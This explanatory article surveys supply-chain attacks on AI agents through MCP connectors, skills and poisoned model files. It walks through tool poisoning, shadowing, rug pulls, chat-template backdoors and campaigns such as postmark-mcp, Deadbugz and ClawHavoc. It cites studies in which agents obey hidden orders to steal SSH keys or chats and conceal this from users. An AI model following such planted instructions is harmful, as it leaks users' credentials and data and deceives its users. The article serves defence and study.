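# Supply-chain attacks on AI systems through plugins, connectors and poisoned models

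## How a third-party component can give instructions to an AI agent

A supply-chain attack reaches its victim through a component or supplier the victim trusts. In 2020, for example, Russian hackers hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network-management program from the American company SolarWinds. The breach affected about 18,000 organisations.

AI agents are language models that can act through tools, for example by running commands or sending email. Some of what their suppliers deliver is text in ordinary English, which the model reads when deciding what to do next, so whoever writes that text can give the agent instructions.

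An agent also picks up new components as it works. Developers of conventional software can list the parts of a program before release and check each one. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on running agents (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), contrasts this with an agent that has to book a flight and a hotel for a conference in Berlin. The agent searches the web and finds a blog post that advertises a corporate discount through an outside service. It then downloads and runs a software library that the post recommends, although nobody who approved the agent had seen the post or the library.

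### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from all the tokens before it. The operator's rules, the user's question and a web page the agent has just fetched reach the model as one long sequence. Prompt injection exploits this arrangement to make the model follow text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction from its user or operator.

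In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions into the conversation, usually to get round the operator's rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the conversation and plants instructions in something the agent will read later. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model complies.

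Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters a database command in a web form and the database runs it. Parameterised queries fixed this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so the database can never interpret the input as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in December 2025 that language models allow no such fix because they only ever predict the next token. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection.

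Developers use special markers to label which text comes from the system prompt, the user or a tool, and they train models to give these roles different authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how well models follow these labels when identifying the role of a piece of text. The researchers trained classifiers to estimate, from a model's internal activity, which role the model assigns to each token. They used identical web text under different labels as training data, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. When the researchers then labelled text written in the style of a user as tool output, its style outweighed the label, and the classifiers still gave "user" an average probability of 76 to 88 per cent across four open models.

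The same researchers asked agents to summarise a web page that contained a hidden order to upload a file of secrets. With a plain hidden order, the attack succeeded in only 0 to 2 per cent of attempts, except against one model, where it succeeded in 26 per cent. When the page also contained forged reasoning in the model's own style, the success rate rose to between 56 and 70 per cent. In a further 1,000 attempts, they kept the order the same and varied only the wording around it. The attack worked 2 per cent of the time where the order registered least as user text inside the model, and 70 per cent of the time where it registered most. Ye and colleagues applied their classifiers only to models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the internal explanation may not apply to the largest systems. The results suggest that models have learned to recognise familiar attacks without learning to recognise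 where text comes from. A crude hidden order will often fail against a recent model, so finding one in a component does not prove that any agent obeyed it.

### The path of one request

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether to take a coat to New York. The assistant has a weather tool and a packaged set of travel instructions, both written by third parties. The weather tool is based on a harmless example in *Tools* (2026), part of the specification for the Model Context Protocol, a standard explained below.

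1. The application starts with a system prompt, which holds standing directions for the model. The operator, the company that runs the application, wrote it.
2. The application asks the weather server what tools it offers. The server returns a name, a description ("Get current weather information for a location") and the inputs that the tool accepts. The server's author wrote all of this, and the model reads it.
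3. The application also adds the name and description of each installed skill, here the travel instructions. If the description seems relevant to the question, the model reads the full instruction file as well. The skill's author wrote both.
4. A chat template, a small program shipped with the model, turns the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the user's question into the exact text the model reads. It inserts the markers that separate one speaker from another. The model's maker wrote the template, unless somebody else changed it before passing the model on. It runs again every time the application calls the model.
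5. The model produces a request to use the weather tool, with "New York" as the location. The application sends the request to the server, and the server runs its own code.
6. The server returns a line of text: 72°F and partly cloudy. The server's author controls this text. A tool that fetches email or web pages would instead return the words of whoever wrote the email or the page.
7. The model reads the result and either answers the user or calls another tool, such as the user's calendar. If the result contained a hidden order, this is where the order could become an action.

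*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes the usual ranking of whose instructions should prevail in a conflict: the developer's first, then the operator's, the user's, and finally those from the environment, which includes whatever tools return. Chu finds that, in practice, most agents treat text from the environment as highly trustworthy. The ranking does not include component suppliers, and Chu assumes they deserve no trust.

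An installed component's instructions can nevertheless take priority over the user's. Skill descriptions go into the system prompt, and *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that an active skill's instructions have the operator's authority. It adds that models differ in what they do when a skill's instructions conflict with the user's. A chat template can rank even higher, because it can place text ahead of the operator's system prompt, as *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) showed.

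### Plugins, connectors, skills and models

A plugin is an installable add-on that gives an agent new tools, instructions or code. ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI offered in 2023 and 2024, were a restricted form. Their code ran only on the provider's servers, a manifest listed every permitted operation, and each plugin had to pass a review before publication. Li and colleagues use them as a baseline and find that later mechanisms gave up most of these protections for flexibility.

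A connector is software that links an agent or application to an outside service, usually with stored access rights. These rights are often held as an OAuth token, a credential that lets one application act in another on a user's behalf. For example, a user who links an assistant to an online calendar signs in once and approves the link. The calendar service then issues a token, which the connector uses from then on instead of a password. Anyone who copies the token can usually do whatever the connector could, until the token expires or the user revokes it.

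Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Agents use it to discover and call tools offered by MCP servers. Before MCP, linking five applications to ten services could take fifty separate integrations. With a common protocol, each application and service needs to add support only once. An MCP server may run on a remote machine or on the user's computer with the user's access rights. Besides tools, it can offer reusable prompts and data sources, which the MCP documentation calls "resources".

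The protocol's maintainers know that servers may be hostile. The earlier revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), describes tools as arbitrary code execution and advises applications to distrust descriptions of a tool's behaviour unless they come from a trusted server. The current text recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call. Each application decides whether to apply these rules, and distrusting descriptions is hard in practice because the model needs them to choose the right tool. A server may also change its list of tools after a user has approved the server based on that list.

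A skill is a folder of written instructions, and often scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December, and several dozen agent products now support it. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) compares writing a skill to preparing an onboarding guide for a new employee. Like such a guide, a skill consists entirely of instructions, which creates a risk because a filter that looks for commands hidden in data can do little to identify malicious ones. Developers can also download skills unintentionally as part of a software project. Guidance for the Agent Skills standard suggests loading these only after the user has marked the project folder as trusted.

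Users find many of these components in registries, which are public catalogues of plugins, connectors, skills or models that they can install. According to Li and colleagues, the major skill marketplaces require no security review before publication. Once a user approves a skill, the approval covers every later session. It applies to the skill, not to a particular version of its text, so the author, or an attacker who has taken over the author's account, can rewrite the instructions and keep the approval. Anthropic recommends installing skills only from trusted sources and auditing the files of any others, though an audit at installation cannot cover later changes.

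Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are also distributed through registries. Models for use on local machines often come as GGUF files, which bundle weights, settings and a chat template in a single file. In April 2026 Hugging Face, the largest platform for such models, hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories, according to Fogel and colleagues. The original makers usually publish only the full-size weights. Volunteers compress these into GGUF files and republish them, so users often get a model from a stranger rather than from its maker, and they tend to take a high download count as a sign of safety.

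The chat template inside a model file is easy to overlook. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* shows that two models built on the same base can need different markers, and warns that using the wrong ones makes a model perform drastically worse. Users therefore have good reason to leave the bundled template unchanged, and are unlikely to read it.

### Instructions, code and credentials

A bad component can do harm through injected instructions, ordinary malicious code or access to credentials. Incident reports often don't distinguish between these, although they need different defences. The weather server can illustrate all three.

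Suppose first that the tool's author adds a sentence to its description telling the model to copy a private file into the location field. This is an injected instruction, and hiding one in a tool's description is called tool poisoning. The server's code may be entirely normal, in which case a malware scanner would find nothing. The theft succeeds only if the model follows the instruction.

If the server runs on the user's computer, its author could instead write a few lines of code that open the file and send it away. This attack doesn't depend on the model's judgement and would work just as well in a program with no AI. Skills make it harder to separate attacks that instruct the model from attacks that run code, because a skill's written instructions can direct the agent to run a script from the same folder. As Li and colleagues point out, the model never reads the script's source code.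 The agent receives only the output and cannot tell what else the script did.

An intruder can steal credentials without involving the model or the user's computer. By breaking into the company behind a connector, the intruder can copy its customers' OAuth tokens and use them to read the customers' data directly. The intruder's requests then look to the calendar service like requests from the connector.

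Attackers combine these methods. An injected instruction may start a script that collects tokens for a later break-in elsewhere. For any incident, it therefore helps to ask separately how the attacker got in and what they took.

It also matters whether a component is malicious or merely vulnerable. A malicious component does what its author or a hijacker intends, while a vulnerable one contains an honest mistake that someone else can exploit. In July 2025 the security company JFrog disclosed a vulnerability in mcp-remote, a program that connects MCP applications to remote servers. A hostile server could use it to run commands on the user's machine, a code attack that involves no prompt injection. The developers fixed the flaw in a new version. Updating quickly helps protect users of a vulnerable component, but if a component has been hijacked, the update may contain the malicious code.

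### Triggers, persistence and lateral movement

Some components contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a particular input appears. The trigger is the word, phrase or condition that activates the backdoor, though researchers use the term in two rather different senses.

In the attack that Fogel and colleagues describe, an altered chat template checks the user's latest message for a trigger phrase. When the phrase appears, the template inserts the attacker's hidden instructions. Otherwise, it behaves like the original. The trigger can be a natural phrase that a user types innocently in the course of work.

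*Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025) concerns models that an attacker has poisoned during training to obey the text next to a particular marker. The user doesn't have to type the marker. The attacker puts it next to an instruction in a document or web page, where an agent running the poisoned model may read it.

After the first success, an attacker may seek persistence and lateral movement. Persistence is the ability to keep a foothold across restarts, new sessions and updates. For instance, a malicious skill might add a line to AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that some agents load at startup, and so influence sessions in which nobody uses the skill. Lateral movement means going from the first compromised system to others that it can reach. For example, an attacker might find cloud passwords on a developer's laptop and use them to enter the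 employer's servers.

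## Malicious connectors: poisoned tool descriptions, postmark-mcp and Deadbugz

*MCP Security Notification* (Invariant Labs, 1 April 2025) gave tool poisoning its name. Invariant Labs, a security company, had written an MCP server with a single tool, which added two numbers, and connected it to Cursor, a popular coding assistant. The tool's description contained instructions for the model to read two files before each addition and put their contents into a spare input field. One file listed the user's other MCP servers, often with credentials for them. The other was an SSH key, which lets its holder log in to other machines as the user. Further instructions were to keep quiet about the files and fill the answer with an explanation of arithmetic. Cursor's agent read the files and sent their contents to the server, so the attack stole credentials without any malicious code.

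### How a description reaches the model

A tool description often starts as a comment in a program. Beretta, Carlock and Pease, writing for the software company Elastic, show this with FastMCP, a library for building MCP servers. The library turns an ordinary function into a tool. The function's name becomes the tool's name, the programmer's comment becomes the description, and the function's inputs become the fields the model must fill in. FastMCP handles a comment that contains orders the same way as one that explains the function.

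The application usually loads the tool descriptions from every connected server at the start of a session, before the user asks for anything. An instruction hidden in a description can therefore influence even the model's first choice of tool. Trail of Bits (2025), in *Jumping the line*, called this "line jumping" because the instructions reach the model before any check that runs when the agent calls a tool.

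Two days later, the same security firm published *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025), about a tool description that has no effect until the user types a common phrase. The model then sends the attacker the whole conversation so far. An attacker could also choose a trigger that appears only alongside valuable data, such as an access key or the name of an internal project.

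### How one server can misuse another's tools

Invariant Labs also connected Cursor to two servers, a legitimate one for sending email and a malicious one with a tool for adding numbers. That tool's description contained a rule about the email tool, and Cursor's agent sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The company calls this interference "shadowing".

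Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), published on 7 April, combined shadowing with a change of description after approval. The researchers connected an agent to an honest connector for WhatsApp, which could list chats and send messages, and to a server of their own that offered a random fact of the day. The attack had five steps:

1. The user installs the fact server and approves it. Its description is harmless.
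2. The second time the server starts, it returns a different description under the same tool name. Some applications had shown users the first description, but they gave no notice of the change.
3. The new description contains rules for the WhatsApp tool. The agent should address every message to a number that belongs to the attacker and attach any chats it has already listed. The text presents this as a technical requirement.
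4. The user asks the agent to send somebody a greeting. The model has both servers' descriptions in its context, and it fills in the WhatsApp tool's fields as the fact server's description demands.
5. The WhatsApp connector sends the greeting and the attached chats to the attacker.

The agent never called the attacker's tool. Isolating the malicious server from the rest of the computer would not have stopped the attack, since the server only had to supply text. In a log of the agent's actions, the theft would appear as a trusted connector sending a message. The theft was limited to chats that the agent had already fetched.

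Invariant Labs calls a change like the one in step 2 a "rug pull". The software developer Simon Willison, commenting on the demonstrations in April 2025, warned against combining private data, untrusted instructions and a way to send data out. MCP makes this easy to do by accident, because each connector may look harmless when the user adds it.

In a second experiment, Invariant Labs sent the user a WhatsApp message containing similar instructions instead of using a malicious server. The agent read the message while listing the chats and leaked the user's contacts. The researchers had to adapt the wording to the format of the chat list and found this attack slightly harder. They suggest this may be because models give tool results less authority than tool descriptions.

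### How often models obey

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) made the first large measurement of tool poisoning. They took 45 working MCP servers with 353 tools between them and added one poisoned tool at a time to the list that the model reads. They gave 20 model configurations an innocent request and recorded the resulting tool call. An attack counted as successful only if the model used one of the legitimate tools to do what the attacker wanted. Attacks succeeded in 36.5 per cent of valid responses on average. The rate was highest for OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8 per cent, and lowest for Alibaba's Qwen3-14b with its reasoning mode off, at 5.1 per cent.

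Attacks that changed only a detail of the user's request, such as the recipient of an email, worked most often, succeeding 46.7 per cent of the time. Attacks that used a supposed background rule to make the model call a different tool succeeded 26.7 per cent of the time. Models almost never recognised the attacks. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in fewer than 3 per cent of cases. When attacks failed, it was usually because the model ignored the poisoned text.

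The attack's success depended heavily on how the orders were worded. Wang and colleagues took orders written for tool results in an older benchmark and moved them into tool descriptions without rewriting them. The success rate fell to almost zero. A description is in the context from the start, so an order in it needs a condition for when it applies, and these orders had none. The result is therefore compatible with Invariant Labs' impression that descriptions are the easier route.

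They also concluded that more capable models are often more vulnerable, because they follow instructions better. Switching on the reasoning mode of Qwen3-32b raised the attack success rate from 23.7 to 58.5 per cent. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) reached a similar conclusion after testing models mostly from 2024 and 2025. The five most capable complied in over 89 per cent of cases.

*MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) offers only partial support. Among its 13 models, those that completed more tasks tended to resist fewer attacks (a correlation of −0.57), but there was no significant difference between reasoning models and others. However, the paper compared different models, whereas Wang and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in the same model, which isolates the effect of reasoning better.

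Zong and colleagues used longer tasks than Wang and colleagues, in areas such as financial analysis and web search. In one case, the user asks who holds shares in Johnson & Johnson, and poisoned tool information changes the company to Tesla. The agent plans the task correctly but looks up the wrong company. Across 245 cases, the attack success rate ranged from 29.8 per cent against Qwen3-235B to 48.2 per cent against o4-mini.

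These totals include attacks other than tool poisoning. A quarter of the cases involved malicious input from the user's side or tampering with the application, and the tampering succeeded 81.9 per cent of the time. Among poisoned descriptions, those that redirected the agent to another tool succeeded in 70.6 per cent of cases, while the other kinds averaged 19.1 per cent.

Attackers can also automate the writing of poisoned descriptions. In *MCP-ITP*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used one language model to draft them, a second to judge whether they looked malicious and a third to act as the targeted agent. The first model then revised its drafts based on the results. The researchers considered only implicit tool poisoning, in which the agent never calls the poisoned tool, and took 548 such cases from MCPTox.

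The success rate against o1-mini rose from 59.5 per cent with handwritten descriptions to 82.9 per cent with optimised ones. One scanner flagged 17.2 per cent of the handwritten descriptions but only 1.0 per cent of the optimised ones. The detection rate of a stricter method fell from 77.4 to 31.4 per cent.

The paper's highest figure, 84.2 per cent, is less reliable. It is for GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, for which Li, Wang and colleagues give a handwritten baseline of 48.2 per cent. Wang and colleagues' results for the same model and type of attack range from 1.2 to 6.8 per cent, so some of the apparent gain may come from a different set-up. The rate barely changed for some models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, where it rose from 46.0 to 47.6 per cent.

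Most models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested 18 models, including newer ones such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They ran each model against 45 attacks in each of 12 frameworks, for a total of 9,720 combinations. Frameworks are the software libraries developers use to build agents, though one of the 12 was a plain connection to OpenAI's interface. The tools really ran, and a server the researchers controlled recorded any data sent to it.

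Attacks succeeded in 22.9 per cent of valid tests overall, but the rate varied widely between models. It was 0.4 per cent for Claude Fable 5, 1.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 49.7 per cent for Amazon's Nova Pro. More capable models are therefore no longer necessarily more vulnerable. In 223 tests, Opus 4.8 explicitly refused and cited the poisoned description. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified the text as a prompt injection but carried out the order anyway, so a warning in an agent's output does not prove that the attack failed.

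The attacks that Shaikh and Montaruli counted as successful also vary in seriousness. In 64.9 per cent of them, the evidence was that the agent had called the attacker's tool. In another 23.0 per cent, there was contact with the attacker's address, and in 12.1 per cent a secret verifiably reached it. Confirmed theft occurred in about 3 per cent of all valid tests.

The researchers tested every model with the same 45 attacks, which implemented and extended published techniques. The low rates for Anthropic's models may not hold against an attacker who tailors a tool description to one of them, as MCP-ITP does automatically.

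*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compared older and newer models in a related setting, where web pages offer tools to an agent in the browser. Five of the attacks relied on the wording of a tool's description. Three of these worked less often on the newer models, with one success rate falling from 35 to 17 per cent, while one was as effective as before and one never worked. Attacks on weaknesses in the protocol itself still succeeded 94 to 100 per cent of the time. Better model judgement evidently helps against persuasive text, but much less against attacks that don't depend on persuasion.

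### Poisoned descriptions in public registries

These tests measure what happens once a poisoned tool is in place, but it is much less clear how many public servers contain one. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) repeats a figure of 5.5 per cent from an earlier study of 1,899 open-source servers. According to *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), that study relied on static analysis, in which software examines a server's files without running it. Static analysis can flag a description that directs the model to do something unusual, but it cannot establish that the author meant harm.

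A larger search found far fewer suspicious cases. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) covered about 31,000 entries in four registries and found suspicious tool descriptions or other metadata in 18 servers, or roughly 0.06 per cent. Five of the 18 appear harmless because their descriptions only mention another tool, as when a tool for listing emails tells the model to use a companion tool to clear a message from the inbox.

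The two studies used different samples and definitions, so neither figure can be used to correct the other exactly. The 5.5 per cent is best understood as the share of public servers in which a scanner found a suspicious pattern, not the share that are malicious.

### postmark-mcp: a hidden copy of outgoing email

In September 2025, researchers at Koi Security found what they described as the first malicious MCP server in real use, though it contained no poisoned tool description.

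Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their software. Its code for an MCP server was on GitHub, but the company had not published a package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software. On 15 September someone else uploaded a copy to npm under the name postmark-mcp. The copied file still named a Postmark employee as its author. The early versions worked as advertised, but Koi reported that version 1.0.16 added one line that put an address controlled by the publisher in the hidden-copy (BCC) field of outgoing messages.

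This was ordinary malicious code, not prompt injection. The agent called the email tool with the recipient, subject and text that the user wanted. The server then added the extra address and reported that it had sent the email. The model had nothing suspicious to read, so the server would have sent the copies even if the model had resisted every attack in the tests above.

Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) makes the same distinction and prints the full code of version 1.0.18. The line appears in the tool for ordinary emails but not in the tool for template-based emails, so reports that the package copied every message are slightly overstated.

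The stolen emails could have contained passwords, reset links or access keys, which an attacker could use for further break-ins. The published accounts name no victim and describe no later break-in.

The accounts also conflict over how long the package was harmless. The dates on npm indicate that it was clean for about two days. Snyk's timeline puts the first version on 15 September and version 1.0.18 by 17 September, and The Hacker News (2025) also dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September. Koi wrote of tools that stay legitimate for months before becoming malicious, and of emails leaking for months, but neither fits these dates. Postmark's statement says the attacker built trust over 15 versions, which is true only in the sense that the publisher released many versions in quick succession. The package had been removed from npm by 25 September, so the malicious code was available for about eight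 days.

Koi estimated that the attack affected about 300 organisations, but described this figure as a guess. It assumed that 20 per cent of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, each by a different organisation. It also assumed that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which gave a total of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails daily.

The number of affected organisations is unknown. Downloads are a poor guide to it, since one company may download a package many times and automated systems download packages too. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads over the package's whole life, some of which must have been of clean versions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* repeats the estimate of 300 organisations but bases it on 15,000 users. Twenty per cent of 15,000 would be 3,000.

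The publisher deleted the package after Koi contacted them, but this did not disable copies already installed. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, lists the package as malicious from version 1.0.16. Postmark advised anyone who had used it to remove it, check their email logs and consider replacing credentials they had sent by email.

### Deadbugz: instructions that appear after three calls

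The Deadbugz campaign used injected instructions, and its server changed its text as Invariant Labs had demonstrated. On 10 August 2026, one GitHub account sent 23 pull requests to unrelated AI and developer-tool projects within 74 minutes. A pull request is a proposed change that a project's maintainers can merge or reject. Ariel Fogel reported the campaign two days later in *Deadbugz* (2026), written for the security company Pillar Security.

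Seventeen of the requests added a remote MCP server called productivity-suite to a project's configuration. Another four pointed to a hidden script on the developer's own computer, and two proposed a directory or listing entry. A developer who opened a project with the changed configuration could have connected an agent to the server without choosing to install it.

The server offered two working tools, one for formatting text and one for summarising it. It also counted each client's tool calls. After the third call, it responded to any new request for its tool list or reusable prompts with altered text. This text instructed the agent to search for SSH keys, Amazon cloud credentials, command history and the configuration of Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. It also instructed the agent to hide the search from the user. An MCP server can announce that its tool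 list has changed, and a compatible application can then fetch the new list, so the altered text can arrive mid-session.

The delay makes the server harder to catch. A reviewer or scanner that connects, reads the tool list and tries one tool sees only harmless text, but a normal user soon makes a third call. A registry search that reads each description once would also miss the malicious text.

Fogel confirmed the behaviour by reading the server's public source code and by sending harmless text to the live server until the altered instructions came back. This shows that the server sent the instructions, but not that any agent followed them. Judging by the tests above, that would depend heavily on the model.

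When Fogel checked, no maintainer had merged any of the 23 requests through GitHub's usual mechanism. Nineteen were closed and four were still open. Some project may still have adopted a change, since maintainers can copy one by hand, and anybody who connected to the server directly would also have been exposed. The report identifies no such person and no stolen credentials. It attributes the campaign to the GitHub account and gives no motive.

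Any theft through the remote server would have required injected instructions, because the agent itself would have had to find the credentials. The four requests that pointed to a local script also carried the risk of ordinary malicious code.

### Fixes, and whether approval prompts help

In its first notice, Invariant Labs recommended that applications show users the full description that the model reads, tie each approval to a particular version of the server and its tools, and control the flow of data between servers. To detect changes after approval, an application could store a short fingerprint computed from the approved description and check the current description against it before using the tool. Sixteen months later, Fogel made a similar recommendation, that an application should tell the user when an approved server changes a tool's definition and require fresh approval before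 the new text can influence any sensitive action.

MCP's maintainers have mostly responded with the guidance described earlier, which applications can ignore. Shaikh and Montaruli found no deliberate defence against tool poisoning in the code of their 12 frameworks. Attacks succeeded between 23 and 26 per cent of the time against nine of them. Two others did better by accident. Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6 per cent because it rejects two tools with the same name, and AG2's was 4.6 per cent because of limits on how it runs tools. The researchers sent five reports to four vendors, which rejected all of them. Their audit covered libraries for developers, so finished applications such as Cursor may have added their own checks.

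Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (11 April 2025) announced a free tool that looks for poisoned descriptions and later changes to them. Snyk now offers the tool. Simple scanning has clear limits, though. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that searches descriptions for suspicious patterns, and it rejected only 20 of their 45 attacks and wrongly rejected 7.2 per cent of 125 harmless descriptions.

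Warning the model helps even less on average. Zong and colleagues put a safety reminder before each user request, and the overall attack success rate fell only from 39.9 to 38.7 per cent, a difference that could be chance. The reminder cut credential theft by 21 percentage points, but attacks that used a tool with a name similar to a trusted one succeeded more often.

Approval prompts did not prevent the attacks of April 2025. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call to the adding tool, but its dialog left out the stolen SSH key, even in the extended view. In the WhatsApp attack, the dialog appeared to show only a short greeting, because the user had to scroll right to see the stolen chats in the same field. The dialog did show the attacker's phone number, but people who rely on their contact list seldom memorize numbers.

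Users also find it hard to judge a server when they install it. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) cites user studies in which many people struggled to identify malicious MCP servers. The benchmarks above tested agents without a user who could refuse, so they cannot show how many attacks a careful person would stop.

Users are more likely to catch an attack when the approval prompt concerns a sensitive action and shows that action in full. A user who has asked an agent to format a paragraph may well notice a request to read an SSH key. Fogel recommends that applications apply fixed rules to such file reads, outgoing email and code changes, regardless of any instructions in a tool description. Asking for approval again whenever a description changes would have warned users in both the WhatsApp attack and Deadbugz. It would not have helped users of postmark-mcp, because the description stayed the same and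 the server added the hidden address after any approval.

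## Malicious skills in public registries

The documentation of an ordinary software package has no effect until a programmer reads it, but an agent reads a skill's documentation in order to act on it. The agent may install a program that the text lists as a prerequisite, or copy a code example and run it. In both cases, it uses the user's access to files and accounts.

A malicious skill doesn't need a flaw in the agent's software. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that the skill can work through accounts the agent is already logged in to. Skills also carry no cryptographic signature to confirm their origin, according to HiddenLayer, another security company.

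Some skills can do harm before the model reads them. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a skill's instruction file may include commands that run while the skill loads, to gather information for the model. Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026) warns that a malicious command in the file runs before the model can refuse it.

### ClawHavoc

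OpenClaw is an AI assistant that people run on their own computers and often connect to their email, WhatsApp and calendars. Its users find skills in ClawHub, a public registry. In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish there, according to VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*. Attackers signed up in late January and uploaded skills containing malware.

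Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov did the audit with the help of an OpenClaw bot and checked every finding himself.

The skills imitated things that OpenClaw users were likely to want. Koi counted 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities, 51 finance and social media tools, and 34 tools for Polymarket, a prediction market. Another 29 had names close to ClawHub's own, to catch people who mistyped it, and 28 posed as automatic updaters. (Koi's category counts add up to 345, so a few must overlap or be slightly off.)

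The documentation looked professional, but its prerequisites section listed another program to install. On Windows, this was a trojan that could record keystrokes. It came in a password-protected archive, which automatic scanners could not open, and the documentation included the password. On a Mac, the user had to copy a script from a web page and paste it into the Terminal. The script downloaded Atomic Stealer, which takes saved passwords, browser data, SSH keys, Telegram chats and data from more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Its makers sell it on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month.

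ClawHavoc was an ordinary malware campaign that used skills as bait. When somebody followed the setup steps, the malicious code ran and stole credentials. The attack did not require a model to obey an injected instruction, although an agent with access to the Terminal might have carried out the steps for its user. Koi did not measure how often that happened.

The other six skills delivered their malicious code differently. Two contained working code for searching Polymarket, with one hidden line that gave the attacker control of the computer when somebody ran a search. Three asked users to install a fake authentication tool. The last posed as a weather tool and sent the attacker an OpenClaw settings file, where users keep access keys.

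Other security companies counted malicious skills at about the same time. Snyk scanned 3,984 skills, and Bitdefender and Antiy published figures that Unit 42 and VPN Central repeat.

| Count | Date (2026) | Skills examined | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 1 February | 2,857 | 341 (11.9%) |
| Koi, update | 16 February | over 10,700 | 824 (about 7.7%) |
| Snyk | 5 February | 3,984 | 76 (1.9%) |
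| Antiy, in VPN Central | 5 February | – | 1,184 |
| Bitdefender, in Unit 42 | early February | – | about 17% |

These companies cannot all have been counting the same thing, because Antiy's total for 5 February is higher than Koi's for eleven days later. Snyk included only skills in which a person had confirmed a malicious payload, but it counted a skill again if somebody republished it under another name or author. The source of Snyk's sample is also unclear. Its web article describes all 3,984 skills as coming from ClawHub, but *Technical Report* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), Snyk's fuller account, refers to several major marketplaces.

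Snyk also found at least one critical security issue in 13.4 per cent of the skills. That figure includes careless work by honest authors, so it does not measure malice. None of the counts shows how many people installed the malware.

Koi gave ClawHub a list of the malicious skills to remove. Eight of the 76 malicious skills Snyk had identified were still available when it published its findings. Digital Applied's *OpenClaw ClawHub Security* (2026) describes a partnership with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, as part of the response. By April, ClawHub listings had space for a VirusTotal result and for the registry's own review. Users could still download one skill that the registry's review had rated suspicious with high confidence and whose VirusTotal scan was pending. ClawHub had grown to more than 70,000 skills by June, according to HiddenLayer.

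### Skills that trick people and skills that instruct agents

The main ClawHavoc skills contained instructions for the user, so a model that refuses injected instructions would have offered little protection. HiddenLayer describes other skills with instructions for the agent itself, either to quietly download and run malware or to join a cryptocurrency scheme.

Attackers may also write a malicious skill with both the AI agent and human reviewers in mind. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), based on 35,878 skills submitted to the service, describes skills with instructions hidden from people checking the files.

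Text addressed to agents can also lead to conventional malware. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) traced about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories to one operation, which spread malware called SmartLoader. More than 800 of the repositories posed as skills or MCP servers, and some of these used instructions written for agents. The fake skills and servers appeared more than 600 times in public registries and catalogues. Island measured over 14 million downloads, but that figure covers the whole operation, most of which did not involve skills.

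TrojanPony, a campaign that the security company AIR disclosed on 26 November 2026, relied on ordinary malicious code. *TrojanPony Hid Windows Malware in Fake AI Coding Skills* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the attackers published supposedly improved versions of popular coding skills in 487 GitHub repositories. The copies worked as promised, so users had little reason to suspect them. Each also contained a genuine, digitally signed update program that loaded a malicious library and installed a credential-stealing trojan. Three security scanners passed the copies.

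### How common malicious skills are

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a much larger count in *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, which mostly list skills they find in public GitHub repositories. The researchers searched the code and instructions for 14 suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates. They then ran each candidate in an isolated container with fake credentials and recorded what it did. Two researchers independently reviewed the 762 candidates that showed warning signs and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16 per cent of all the skills collected.

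The true number is higher, since each run lasted at most 60 seconds. The researchers examined 413 of the unconfirmed candidates by hand and found that 1.9 per cent were attacks. If that share holds for all the unconfirmed candidates, they missed about 80 malicious skills. The real prevalence could be several times higher, because 93.2 per cent of the 413 contained triggers that had not activated within the minute, and the paper does not establish how many of these skills would have done harm.

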